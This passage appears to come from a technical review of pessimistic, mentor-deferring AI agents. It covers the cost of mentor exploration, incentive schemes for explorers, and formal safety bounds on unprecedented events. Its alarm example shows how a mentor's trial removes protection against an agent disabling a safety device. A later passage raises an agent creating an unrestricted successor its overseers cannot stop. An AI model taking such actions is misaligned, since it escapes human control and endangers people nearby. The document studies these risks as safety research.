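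| Step | Mentors' share, γ = 0.9 | Mentors' share, γ = 0.99 | Mentors' share, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 93% | 99% |
| 10^6 | 19% | 70% | 96% |
| 10^9 | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| 10^12 | 0.5% | 4% | 32% |

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the mentors' share of steps eventually falls towards zero, but this takes a very long time. At one decision per second, the agent reaches step 10^6 after 12 days, step 10^9 after 32 years and step 10^12 after nearly 32,000 years. With γ at 0.99, the mentors would control about three-quarters of the first million steps, or roughly 200 hours.

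Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to make their proof work, not to save the mentors' time. Their bound on the agent's shortfall has one term for the time spent on handovers and another for what the agent has yet to learn from its mentors. Rarer handovers would take less time but slow the learning. With the cube-root schedule, both terms grow roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of steps. An engineer could try a sparser schedule, but the theorem would no longer guarantee the same rate of learning.

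The agent also hands over to the mentor when it foresees danger, which adds at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) steps in expectation, where −L is again the huge penalty and w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.01, this limit is about 460,000 steps.

Some of this time goes to useful work. A driver who delivers parcels during a handover is doing work the company might have paid for anyway. The time is an extra cost only if the agent could have done the job alone or the mentor could have been doing something more valuable. But under the schedule, a mentor who has nothing new to show spends as much time as one who explores.

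### What an observer learns from a costly demonstration

If a demonstrator avoids poor actions too well, an observer learns little about how poor they are. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) works out this trade-off for multi-armed bandits, problems in which someone repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions with unknown average rewards and no lasting effects. The demonstrator is an algorithm that sees its rewards and gradually settles on the best action. The observer sees only the demonstrator's actions and tries to estimate the average reward of each.

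This is possible because when the demonstrator abandons an action indicates how bad its results were. Suppose the observer knows that the demonstrator drops an action once its average is a certain margin below the best, and that this margin shrinks as trials accumulate. If the margin was 0.2 at the last trial, the action must be about 0.2 worse than the best, because the demonstrator would have dropped a much worse action sooner.

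Guo and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator tries a poor action n times in expectation, with n at least 1, no estimation method can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) for that action. For two standard families of demonstrator algorithm, their own method has an average error of at most a constant times √(ln(n√K)/n), where K is the number of actions. The two bounds shrink at nearly the same rate as n grows.

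With only two actions, the error is roughly proportional to √(Δ/R), where Δ is the difference between the two average rewards and R is the demonstrator's expected regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the better action. To halve the error, the demonstrator has to lose four times as much reward. If the worse action yields 0.2 less reward on average, the demonstrator loses 30 units by trying it 150 times and 120 units by trying it 600 times. In 100 simulated runs for each setting, the squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the regret, as the theory predicts.

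Some demonstrators lose reward without teaching this observer how much better one action is than another. For example, a demonstrator that tries actions at random for a fixed period and then commits to whichever did best reveals only its final choice. A pessimistic agent would learn more from such a mentor because it sees the reward from every trial.

Seeing the rewards doesn't remove the lower limit, however, because the proof also covers an observer who sees them. But the limit matters less for a pessimistic agent, which needs precise knowledge only of the action it might adopt. If that action is better than the mentor's habit, trials of it lose no reward on average. The mentor can also drop poor actions early without keeping the agent from adopting the good one.

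*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) found that a person who does badly alone can do well with help. In its model, a human sees the rewards and asks for an action, and a robot that can't see the rewards decides which action to carry out. One simple human strategy is to ask for the same action again after a reward of 1 and switch at random after a reward of 0. A person using this strategy alone never stops returning to poor actions. But the robot can infer the last reward from each request, so a well-designed robot can do as well as if it had seen every reward.

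They tested this with simulated humans who had 50 rounds and four actions. With help, the simple strategy had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across 12 strategies, those whose first five choices revealed more about the best action usually had lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). But the robot needed an accurate model of the human's strategy. When it assumed that the human already knew the best action and only made occasional mistakes, the simple strategy's regret doubled.

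In a version closer to mentor exploration, where the human's choices always took effect, the simple strategy was much less appealing because each request for a poor action reduced the reward. A pessimistic agent also doesn't need its mentor to signal the rewards, because it already sees them. But in mentor exploration too, the reward a mentor earns is a poor measure of how much an assistant can learn from that mentor. No real people took part. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), lists as future work the errors that arise because risk-averse people explore differently.

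### How people behave when asked to teach

People change their behaviour when they know somebody will learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two online experiments with 60 participants each. They excluded one person from the first and two from the second because of missing data. Some participants did a task and earned a bonus for their own results. Others did the task to show it to a partner, and the partner's results affected the participant's bonus.

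In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Those demonstrating the task chose a route that quickly made their goal clear in 1.82 of every 3 relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

The second experiment is closer to mentor exploration. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Participants knew which colours were safe, but the partner would have to learn this by watching and then use it on a different grid.

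| Measure in the second experiment | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Times a participant returned to an earlier position | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Participants who were teaching walked over safe colours they could have avoided, and looped back and forth between them. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour learned the true values of the colours better from these demonstrations, even though it wasn't designed for deliberate teaching. The two groups won about the same number of points. But crossing a safe tile carried no penalty, so the detours took time without reducing the reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reward people would give up to teach.

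The participants also already knew what they were teaching, so nobody had to do the hard part of exploring, which is stepping on a tile of unknown colour to find out whether it is safe. Later modelling reused the same data, so it isn't an independent replication. Ho, Cushman and colleagues add that demonstration works through a shared understanding that the demonstrator means to communicate, which gives meaning to pauses, repetitions and exaggerations. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no special rule for such signals, so it would learn from the crossings that the tiles are safe but might learn nothing from the looping.

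*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses an example about office supplies to show that a teacher should sometimes give up reward. A human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, but the robot concludes that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

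The paper also tested the idea in simulated navigation with 500 random sets of reward values. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, while an "instructive" one chose a path that showed the robot more about the rewards, for example by visiting two areas of high reward. The robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, whether the reward depended on 3 features or 10. The demonstrators were programs, so the result shows that teaching helps but doesn't show that people would teach this way. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that teaching also emerged in the computed solutions to larger problems of this kind.

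In these games, the human and the robot share the same reward, so the human recovers whatever she gives up to teach the robot, but an employee who demonstrates tasks for a company's agent may not.

Mentors can teach by explaining as well as by demonstrating. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared the two in a cooperative game where teacher and learner sometimes perceived different things. Explanations suffered more from the mismatch, but demonstrations were less likely to convey subtle information. A sentence may take a mentor much less time than 150 trials, but a pessimistic agent can use it only if its world-models connect what the mentor says with what will happen.

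### Paying or persuading people to explore

A company can tell an employee to explore, but drivers who share a navigation service choose their own routes. A driver who cares only about today's journey has little reason to test a road for the benefit of others. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) asks how a planner could get such people to explore without paying them.

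In their example, one action has a fixed but unknown reward somewhere between −1 and 5, and a second has one between −5 and 5, with every value equally likely. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first person takes the first action. If the planner publishes the result, the next person tries the second action only if the first action's reward was 0 or less, which happens with probability one in six.

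Now suppose the planner hides the result but recommends the second action whenever the first reward was 1 or less. Someone who gets this recommendation can work out that the first action earns 0 on average in such cases, the same as the second, and so has no reason to refuse. The probability of a trial doubles to one in three. For people who come later, the recommendation might mean that an earlier trial went well or that nobody has tried the action yet, and the possible benefit in the first case makes up for the possible loss in the second.

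Kremer and colleagues consider the case where each action's reward never varies, so one trial is enough to learn it. They prove that the planner then needs at most a fixed number of people to try both actions, however many people follow. Their practical example is the navigation app Waze, whose president said it sometimes sends drivers down a route because it has no information about that route.

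This kind of persuasion is a poor way to recruit mentors for a pessimistic agent. A mentor needs good reason to believe an action is safe, but the planner's method works by withholding information from explorers.

It can also fail if people have their own sources of information. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and the other has a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Half of the people privately know all the earlier results, and the planner can't tell who they are. If the first action turned out to earn more than 0.4, these people would reject a recommendation to try the second. A planner who may only give recommendations that everyone would want to follow can therefore never test the second action, even though it might earn 1. The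 planner can still succeed in this example by sending other kinds of message, but in other examples no message works.

Even when persuasion works, the planner can recommend exploration only rarely. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) analyses a method of hiding occasional exploration among recommendations that are good for the person receiving them. People will follow these recommendations if the share of exploration is below a third of the expected benefit from switching, counting only the cases where early evidence favours the alternative. If there is a 10% chance that the evidence favours it by 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.03 and exploration must stay below 1% of recommendations. At that rate, 150 trials would take more than 15,000 recommendations. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the burden of exploring this way can be arbitrarily large, depending on what people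 believe at the start.

Paying the mentor is more honest. In the example with 20 untried actions, a mentor who is paid according to reward loses an average of 0.185 units per trial. The owner could compensate the mentor for this loss and add something for risk and effort. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) describes earlier work by Frazier and colleagues on the tradeoff between such payments and the principal's later reward.

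Total payments need not be large. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) describes a scheme in which expected total payments grow more slowly than time, although making no payments also worked well on real data. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) shows that an arbitrarily small budget can be enough, but a smaller budget requires more people. Kremer and colleagues recommend spending the whole budget on the second person, who is the first that might try the unfamiliar action.

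According to *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015), it can be impossible to get anyone to try the best action if payment depends only on the reward obtained. Paying for each trial, regardless of the result, avoids this problem.

But payment may also affect what people report. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) models explorers whose compensation biases their feedback, where neither they nor the planner can separate the bias from the true result. If a mentor rates the results, generous pay could make a poor action look good, and a pessimistic agent's penalty for uncertainty wouldn't correct for this. Measuring the results independently would be safer.

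Most of this research assumes each person acts once and leaves, but an employed mentor stays, can see how the agent uses the demonstrations, and can negotiate. The models fit a large fleet of drivers better, and a fleet also spreads the loss. If 1,000 agents learn from the same 3,000 trials, they recover the 555 units after about six decisions each. But if the agents belong to different companies, each company would prefer that another pay for the trials.

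### Tasks that take hours

When tasks are long, the main burden of exploring is the mentor's time. If a task takes a professional ten hours, 150 demonstrations of one alternative take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Trying 20 alternatives 150 times each would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. Even with early stopping, the 872 trials would take more than four working years. The 17 trials that a perfect alternative needs would still take 170 hours.

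Shorter trials don't always help, because a plan's benefit may appear only at the end. If each step takes a minute and γ is 0.99, a Golden Handcuffs handover near step 1,000,000 lasts almost four hours. If γ is 0.999, it lasts 38 hours, nearly a working week.

Very short handovers waste attention instead, because a mentor has to understand what the agent has been doing before acting. If this takes 15 minutes each time, 150 separate one-minute actions take 40 hours of the mentor's time, of which only two and a half are spent acting. This is a practical weakness of Cohen and Hutter's agent, which hands over one step at a time.

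Saved copies can reduce the time a mentor spends exploring, where the work allows them. A programmer who wants to vary one hour of a ten-hour project can return to a saved version and repeat only that hour, so 150 trials take 150 hours. This works only if the programmer can measure the result soon after the change. Surgeons can't use this method because they can't return a patient to an earlier state.

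## Does the agent stay safe when its mentor explores?

The agent becomes less safe, because the safety theorems only limit the chance that the agent will be the first to cause an event. Once the mentor has caused a disaster, they no longer limit the chance that the agent will cause it too. An exploring mentor causes more kinds of event, so the theorems cover fewer. This matters most where the reward is a poor guide to harm, because a trial can then teach the agent that a dangerous action is rewarded.

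### A disabled alarm

Suppose an agent runs a machine in a factory hall, and its reward measures only output. An alarm stops the machine whenever a sensor detects movement nearby. While the hall is empty, the mentor disables the alarm for five minutes to test whether false alarms are reducing output. Output rises, and she switches the alarm back on. The agent now has evidence that disabling the alarm increases reward.

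Before that Sunday, nobody in the agent's record had disabled an alarm, so Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11 limited the chance that the agent would be the first to do so under any circumstances. The mentor's trial ended that limit for disabling an alarm in general, but each more specific event without a precedent still has its own limit.

| Event | Precedent after the trial? |
|---|---|
| Somebody disables an alarm | Yes |
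| Somebody disables a safety device | Yes |
| Somebody disables an alarm in an empty hall | Yes |
| Somebody disables an alarm while people are inside | No |
| Somebody runs the machine after the alarm has been off for an hour | No |
| Somebody disables two alarms on the same day | No |

The remaining limits are weaker. Suppose the designers chose β so that the agent had at most a 1% chance of being the first to disable an alarm. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, and adding "while people are inside" takes four bits, the limit for that more specific event is 16%. If it takes seven bits, the limit is 128%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. Before the trial, the 1% limit also covered disabling an alarm while people are inside, because that is one way to disable an alarm.

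Short, general descriptions therefore provide much of the protection, including against acts nobody has thought of, but an exploring mentor uses up these descriptions first.

The narrower limits also depend on what the agent can observe. An event in these theorems is a set of recorded histories, so it can include a condition such as "while people are inside" only if the histories show whether people are inside. In both the 2020 and 2026 designs, the histories contain actions, observations and rewards, but not who chose each action. The theorems therefore give no separate limit for cases where the agent, rather than its mentor, chose to disable an alarm.

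The mentor could preserve some protection by making her trials distinctive. If she disables alarms only while displaying a notice that nobody else can post, then the event "somebody disables an alarm with no notice showing" still has no precedent and takes only a few extra bits to describe. Neither design includes such a notice. The notice would also reduce what the agent gains from the trial, since the agent could remain just as pessimistic about disabling an alarm when no notice is showing.

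### First and later occurrences

The altered model in the 2020 proof predicts zero reward from the moment the alarm is disabled. If the mentor disables the alarm and rewards continue, that model loses all its weight and can't restrain the agent again. The guarantee therefore covers that event only until it first happens.

Other altered models aren't ruled out, including one in which reward stops when somebody disables an alarm for the second time. The second occurrence is a separate event, which the theorem covers if a computer can keep count within the allowed time and memory. But Cohen and Hutter allow almost any prior over these models, so their theorem doesn't show how much weaker the limit is for the second or twentieth occurrence.

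Ebtekar and Cohen can give an explicit answer because they specify the prior. They measure novelty by stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts at the present moment. Before the trial, the program "halt when somebody disables an alarm" would have halted the first time the agent did so. After the trial, it halts on that Sunday instead, and a program that halts at a later occurrence must be longer because it has to include the count. For a fixed penalty L, the protection therefore ends after enough repetitions.

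In the earlier illustration, the agent's own policy could not cause an event until its 37th occurrence, so after one trial the agent still could not disable the alarm itself. But a pessimistic agent may need 150 trials before it adopts an action whose rewards vary by chance, and by then the general event, disabling the alarm, has lost its protection. Disabling the alarm while people are inside is more dangerous, and if "while people are inside" takes ten more bits to describe, that event never had any protection of its own.

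The total protection is also limited. Ebtekar and Cohen define a moment's stopping probability as the chance that a randomly written program halts there. Over a whole history, these probabilities add up to less than 1. Their theorem guarantees a handover only where the stopping probability exceeds a threshold, which can happen at fewer than L + 1 moments in the agent's life. A mentor who does many simple things for the first time uses up part of this total.

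Ebtekar and Cohen's design does give mentors some time to undo a trial. "Halt one step after somebody first disables an alarm" is also a short program, so if L is large enough, a mentor acts on the next step too. The same reasoning applies to several steps after that, although they don't work out how many. They point out that a mentor could use one of these steps to shut the agent down. In the alarm example, she could also switch the alarm back on.

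### Mentors who sometimes err

A mentor who disables alarms only in empty halls has zero chance of disabling them with people inside, so Cohen and Hutter's Corollary 12 still covers disabling alarms in an occupied hall. This protection would no longer apply if the mentor had even a tiny chance of doing that by mistake.

Kosoy's 2019 guarantee has the same weakness, since it requires the advisor to have exactly zero probability of taking an unsafe action. Even with such an advisor, her agent is not perfectly safe. It drops unlikely hypotheses and may discard the true one, after which its safety checks rely on false hypotheses. With N hypotheses and a discard threshold of η, the chance that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% with ten hypotheses and η at 0.001.

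In an online exchange, Cohen asked Kosoy whether an advisor with a one-in-a-billion chance of falling into a trap would leave no limit on the agent's chance of falling into one. Kosoy confirmed this for the agent in her paper. She added that the result extends easily to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with probability δ, as long as δ is far below ε, the advisor's minimum probability of taking the best action.

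An exploring mentor could easily fail this looser condition. Suppose she tries ten unfamiliar actions equally often. If one is the best action and another leads to a trap, she is as likely to take the dangerous action as the best one. To meet the condition, she must already be able to tell most of the dangerous actions from the useful ones.

Cohen wanted a limit on the ratio between the agent's chance of an unsafe action and the advisor's that would hold even if the programmers knew neither chance in advance. Kosoy replied that her best bound on regret requires knowing δ and ε. Programmers who don't know them can use settings that change with the planning horizon, so that the assumptions hold once the horizon is long enough. This shows how fast regret shrinks in the long run but gives no figure for any particular horizon.

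Kosoy also pointed out that Cohen's own algorithm, an imitation learner, has a setting, α, that its designers must choose. Cohen answered that choosing α takes only a guess about the prior weight of the advisor's true policy, whereas Kosoy's settings depend on how likely the advisor is to enter each of possibly infinitely many traps. Kosoy replied that she needs stronger assumptions because she wants nearly optimal performance, which the advisor doesn't achieve, while an imitator only has to reproduce the advisor's behaviour.

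For a related agent that doesn't know the reward in advance, Kosoy gave a rough relationship instead of a ratio. The advisor's chance of an unsafe action in any one round is at most about e^(−b), where b measures how strongly the advisor avoids costly actions. The agent's chance of an unsafe action over a planning horizon of T steps is at most about T^(2/3)/b. With a horizon of a million steps, b must be about 100,000 to keep the agent's chance to 10%. The advisor's chance per round would then be around e^(−100,000), which is lower than any human mentor's, especially one who is exploring.

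Kosoy said she could surely derive some relationship for the agent in her 2019 paper but had not studied it. Cohen accepted this, and the exchange ended without Kosoy giving the ratio he had asked for.

The imitation learner does have such a ratio for single steps. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that keeps several plausible models of its demonstrator (the mentor). It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action, and hands over to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, and hands over the remaining 10% of the time.

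As long as the imitator keeps the true model among its candidates, it is no more likely than the mentor to take a given action unaided. The mentor may also take the action during a handover, so the total chance of the action is at most twice the mentor's. For example, if the mentor disables alarms with people inside once in a million decisions, the imitator and mentor together do so at most twice in a million. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's prior weight.

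But small differences accumulate over many steps, and the proved limit for a whole run is extremely weak. Suppose there are two actions and 1,000 steps, the true model has a prior weight of 1/100, and α is 1/10,000. The limit then guarantees that the imitator's chance of an event is below 1% only if the demonstrator's chance is below about e^(−78,000,000).

Cohen and colleagues' simulation was more encouraging. An imitator with about half a million models learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help on an average of 487 steps per run, and no client left. The demonstrator followed fixed preferences and did not explore.

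A pessimistic agent that seeks reward cannot have such a ratio for every event. In Cohen and Hutter's coin-tossing example, suppose an observer is trying to work out whether the coin is fair or biased towards the better action. The observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a bias if the mentor chose every action, but is certain to become that sure if the pessimistic agent acts, whatever β is. Becoming sure of a bias is harmless here, but doing better than a mentor often means taking some of the mentor's rare actions much more often. To keep to a ratio for unsafe actions alone, the agent would have to know which actions are unsafe.

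### Why a mentor might explore more safely

A mentor's trials may still be safer than the agent's own. She may know of dangers that the agent's record doesn't show, such as cleaners coming in at certain hours. She can start with small changes that she knows how to undo. People also seldom carry out a long harmful plan by accident, for the same reason that random choices seldom complete a long useful one.

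The evidence for small steps is the strongest. In the DART experiments, a supervisor correcting small disturbances lost far less reward than a learner acting on its own. The evidence for local knowledge is weaker. In Cohen and colleagues' test of Mentee, the mentor explored without entering a trap only because the programmers had built it to avoid traps.

Ebtekar and Cohen count it as an advantage of their design that a mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every catastrophic one. This is true of a mentor who keeps to habit, just as a driver who always takes the main road doesn't need to know which bridges are weak. A mentor who explores loses this advantage because she has to judge whether untried actions are catastrophic, as a driver on a new route has to judge bridges she has never crossed.

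Deliberate exploration also weakens the accidental protection that Cohen and Hutter describe, in which complexity keeps mentors away from dangerous sequences they would not recognise. In the free-play experiment, curious people covered far more kinds of interaction than random movement did. A mentor who explores this way could find useful plans, but could also complete a dangerous sequence without recognising it.

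Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. Suppose one mentor disables the alarm, and her run of steps ends before she can restore it. The next mentor starts the machine as usual, which has always been safe with the alarm on. The combination is unsafe, even though each mentor's behaviour may be safe on its own.

The timing of handovers makes this more likely. A Golden Handcuffs handover lasts a fixed number of steps, whether or not the mentor has finished. If the agent then detects danger, any of the mentors may take over, including one who doesn't know about the test. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands over one step at a time, so a mentor who disables the alarm may not get another step to restore it.

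Some trials also have results that a later mentor can't undo. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent might create a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. A mentor who launches a second program as an experiment sets a precedent for the agent to launch programs too.

### Safeguards for the mentor's trials

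Of the main safeguards, reversible trials have the best support in this research, and formal verification of adventurous mentors has the least.

The theoretical support for reversible trials comes from work on imitators in environments that restart. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell about an imitator that rarely errs in the situations its demonstrator visits. When the imitator acts for itself, the simplest upper bound on its errors grows with the square of the task's length. If it can approximately recover from mistakes, a better training method gives a bound that grows only in proportion to the length, which is 100 times lower for a task of 100 steps. This result concerns a learner's errors, not a mentor's trials, but it shows how much the ability to recover can keep errors from compounding.

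The mentor also has to keep control until she has undone the trial. Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and colleagues (2021) in which an imitator starts asking for help when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops only when it falls below a lower one. The imitator needed more help in total but handed over control fewer times. Designers could try a similar rule for a pessimistic agent, but a button that lets the mentor keep control until she has finished would be simpler.

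Rehearsing in a simulation first can reveal dangers without anyone getting hurt, but only those that the simulation reproduces. Kosoy mentions tasks such as surgery and controlling a spacecraft, where a simulation may miss some details of the physical world. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. No simulation could anticipate all the clients' needs, and the representative can't restart a relationship with a real client.

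Simulated trials also affect the agent's precedents. If the agent can tell the simulation from reality, "somebody disables an alarm outside the simulation" still has no precedent, so the protection remains, but the agent may stay too pessimistic to use what it saw. If the agent can't tell them apart, a simulated trial removes the protection against a real one. The mentor could avoid this by rehearsing out of the agent's sight, then carrying out for real only the trials that went well.

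The theorems can treat a mentor and a second person with a veto as a single mentor. If the second person always blocks attempts to disable an alarm while people are inside, the pair has zero probability of doing so, and Corollary 12 covers that act again. An imperfect veto also helps. If the mentor proposes a dangerous action in 1 of every 1,000 decisions and the second person misses 1 in 100 of these, the pair takes a dangerous action in 1 of every 100,000 decisions. The veto reduces Kosoy's δ and barely affects ε, as long as the second person approves most useful trials. But two people with the same training may miss the same dangers, in which case the veto helps much less.

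Ebtekar and Cohen suggest, but do not attempt, formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement. If it worked for adventurous mentors, using verified programs as mentors could also keep the agent from taking any action that none of the mentors would take. When all the mentors are short programs, this category of actions also has a short description, so the agent never takes such an action if L is large enough.

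It seems feasible to prove that a mentor program meets some useful requirements, such as never disabling an alarm while its sensor indicates that people are nearby. Proving that the program never causes harm is much harder, because the proof would need an accurate model of what unfamiliar actions do, and the mentor explores because no one has such a model.

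## Can the agent become more competent than the mentor's exploration?

An agent can usually beat its mentor's average, because it can repeat the mentor's better choices and leave out the rest. It can beat the mentor's best run if it can combine parts of different runs, which depends on what its world-models predict for untested combinations. Succeeding at a kind of task nobody has tried is harder, because the safety guarantees block many unprecedented outcomes, including good ones as well as disasters.

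No theorem shows that the agent will outperform its mentor in general. Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee stronger than matching the mentor that would not also lead the agent to be destroyed or incapacitated. The case that the agent can surpass its mentor therefore rests on special examples, one simulation and informal arguments.

### Beating the mentor's average

In Cohen and Hutter's coin-toss example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. They prove in Theorem 15 that the agent comes to pick heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism.

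The proof starts from the guarantee that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, so its discounted reward must stay at about 0.75 or higher. Suppose the agent picks tails, and heads never gets ahead of tails in the steps that follow. The best the agent can then do is alternate, starting with tails. Because early rewards count for more, this is worth slightly less than 0.75 (0.737 with a discount factor of 0.9), which would break the guarantee. Heads must therefore get ahead within a limited number of steps, 48 in this case. The same argument applies whenever the agent picks tails.

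The proof guarantees only a tiny improvement. The agent's share of heads is at least 51% with a discount factor of 0.9, and at least 50.07% with 0.99. An agent whose world-models all agreed that heads always earns 1 would pick heads every time. But a mentor who tosses a coin 1,000 times typically gets a longest run of about nine heads, so the agent may keep a model in which ten heads in a row lead to disaster. It can then repeat a cycle of nine heads and one tails, which earns 0.95 on average, still far more than its mentor earns.

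Theorem 15 implies that an observer of the agent's choices is certain to become 99% sure of a bias eventually, while the safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause that event. Both results can hold only if the mentor probably causes it, by tossing heads during a handover after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to 99%. The safety theorem allows this because it limits only the agent's final step, not the earlier steps that can leave the mentor one step away.

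The agent doesn't plan for the mentor to finish what it started. It values each plan as if it would carry out the whole plan itself, and Ebtekar and Cohen describe their Golden Handcuffs agent as optimising in the same way. If the mentor does finish what the agent started, it is by chance or on the mentor's own initiative.

Exploring also lowers the mentor's average reward, which makes it easier for the agent to beat. In the earlier example with 20 untried actions, the habit earns 0.7 and the untried actions average 0.515. If the mentor explores in 10% of decisions, its average falls to about 0.68. The agent can beat this by copying the habit, without learning anything from the exploration. A fairer comparison is with what the mentor earned before exploring.

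Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 5 sets a higher standard. It shows that the true value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least the value that any mentor-model would have in any world-model, provided the agent never rules out either model. So an agent that still thinks its mentor might be brilliant can't settle permanently for mediocre results. It has to keep deferring until it learns to do as well as a brilliant mentor would or finds evidence that its mentor isn't brilliant. But this standard depends on what the agent considers possible, so an agent that has ruled out a brilliant mentor can settle for less.

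### How Mentee outperformed its mentor

The clearest experimental case is the grid test described earlier, in which Mentee collected more reward than its randomly moving mentor. Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with three asymptotically optimal exploring agents: Inq, BayesExp and an agent based on Thompson sampling.

If a random mentor spends a quarter of its time on dispensers, which give a reward of 1 three times out of four, it averages about 0.19 per step. An agent that finds a dispenser and stays there averages 0.75. Mentee needs no skill that its mentor lacks, because it only has to remember where the dispensers are and go back to them.

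Mentee maximises expected reward, but in this grid it has nearly the same reason as a pessimistic agent to leave unvisited cells to its mentor. Under its prior, an unvisited cell is equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, and a trap loses it 30 reward per step forever, so the average is about −7.3 per step. The test is therefore more relevant to pessimistic agents than the difference in design suggests, although it doesn't include one.

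The success also depended on a suitable set of world-models. Mentee treated each cell's contents as fixed and independent of the others, so it could use what it learned about a cell in one visit on every later route. Its planner looked only six steps ahead and used random simulations to estimate results, which made it slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away. Cohen and colleagues report similar results with several other random seeds. They also warn that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction.

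### Learning from several imperfect mentors

An agent with several mentors can sometimes outperform every one of them. Suppose half of all mornings are foggy. Driver A scores 0.9 on clear mornings and 0.5 in fog, and driver B does the reverse, so each averages 0.7. An agent that drives like A on clear mornings and like B in fog scores 0.9.

Ebtekar and Cohen's performance theorem guarantees only part of this gain. At almost every step, their agent nearly matches the highest value any mentor offers from that point on, calculated as if that mentor stayed in control forever. With a discount factor of γ, following A from a clear morning is worth 0.9 − 0.2γ, which is 0.8 when γ is 0.5 and 0.702 when γ is 0.99. The agent may well reach 0.9, but the theorem guarantees less of the improvement as the agent gives more weight to the future.

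Several mentors can also cancel out each other's mistakes. If five people each choose correctly between two actions 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is correct about 68% of the time. With 25 people, this rises to 85%. A learner that copies the majority can therefore do better than every individual it learned from. A pessimistic agent instead judges actions by their results, but it becomes certain sooner about the most popular action because that action gets the most trials. Neither learner benefits from having more mentors if they all make the same mistake.

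### Repeating a rare action too often

The agent beats its mentor's average by taking some of the mentor's rarer actions more often, but this can also produce very strange behaviour. Suppose a driver stops and waits in 2% of steps. An agent rewarded for avoiding accidents might wait at every step. The driver might wait at any given step, so the rule against actions the mentor would never take doesn't forbid any of these waits. But the chance that the driver would wait 1,000 times in a row is about 1 in 10^1,699.

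*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* studies penalties for straying from the mentor's policy, which discourage this behaviour but don't necessarily prevent it. If the penalty for an action is the logarithm of how much more often the agent takes it than the mentor does, always waiting incurs a penalty of about 3.9 units per step, multiplied by a weight the designers choose. A large enough reward for waiting would outweigh this penalty. Staying close to what a mentor might do at each step therefore doesn't ensure that the whole sequence is sensible.

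Limits on whole sequences give more protection. "Nobody has moved for 1,000 steps" is an event with a short description, so Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers it if it has never happened before. But the theorem covers an unprecedented long run of good choices in the same way.

### Beating the mentor's best run

To do better than anything the mentor has done, the agent has to combine parts of different runs. Suppose a task has ten choices in a row, each with four possible actions, one of which is right. That makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible plans. If the result of each choice depends only on the current situation, and every run reaches all ten choices, the agent needs evidence about only 10 × 4 = 40 combinations of choice and action. The mentor can show them all in four runs by taking the first action throughout one run, the second throughout the next, and so on.

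A mentor who chooses at random gets an average of 2.5 out of ten choices right per run. In a set of 100 runs, the best run most often gets six right, and the chance that any run gets all ten right is about 1 in 10,500. The agent can still work out the perfect plan from these runs, because each action appears about 25 times at each choice.

If rewards vary by chance, the agent needs repeated trials. In the earlier calculation, it took 150 trials to show that an action averaging 0.8 is better than a habit earning 0.7. Covering 40 averages at once raises this to about 335 trials for each, which the mentor can supply in 1,340 runs. Testing every plan separately 150 times would take about 157 million runs.

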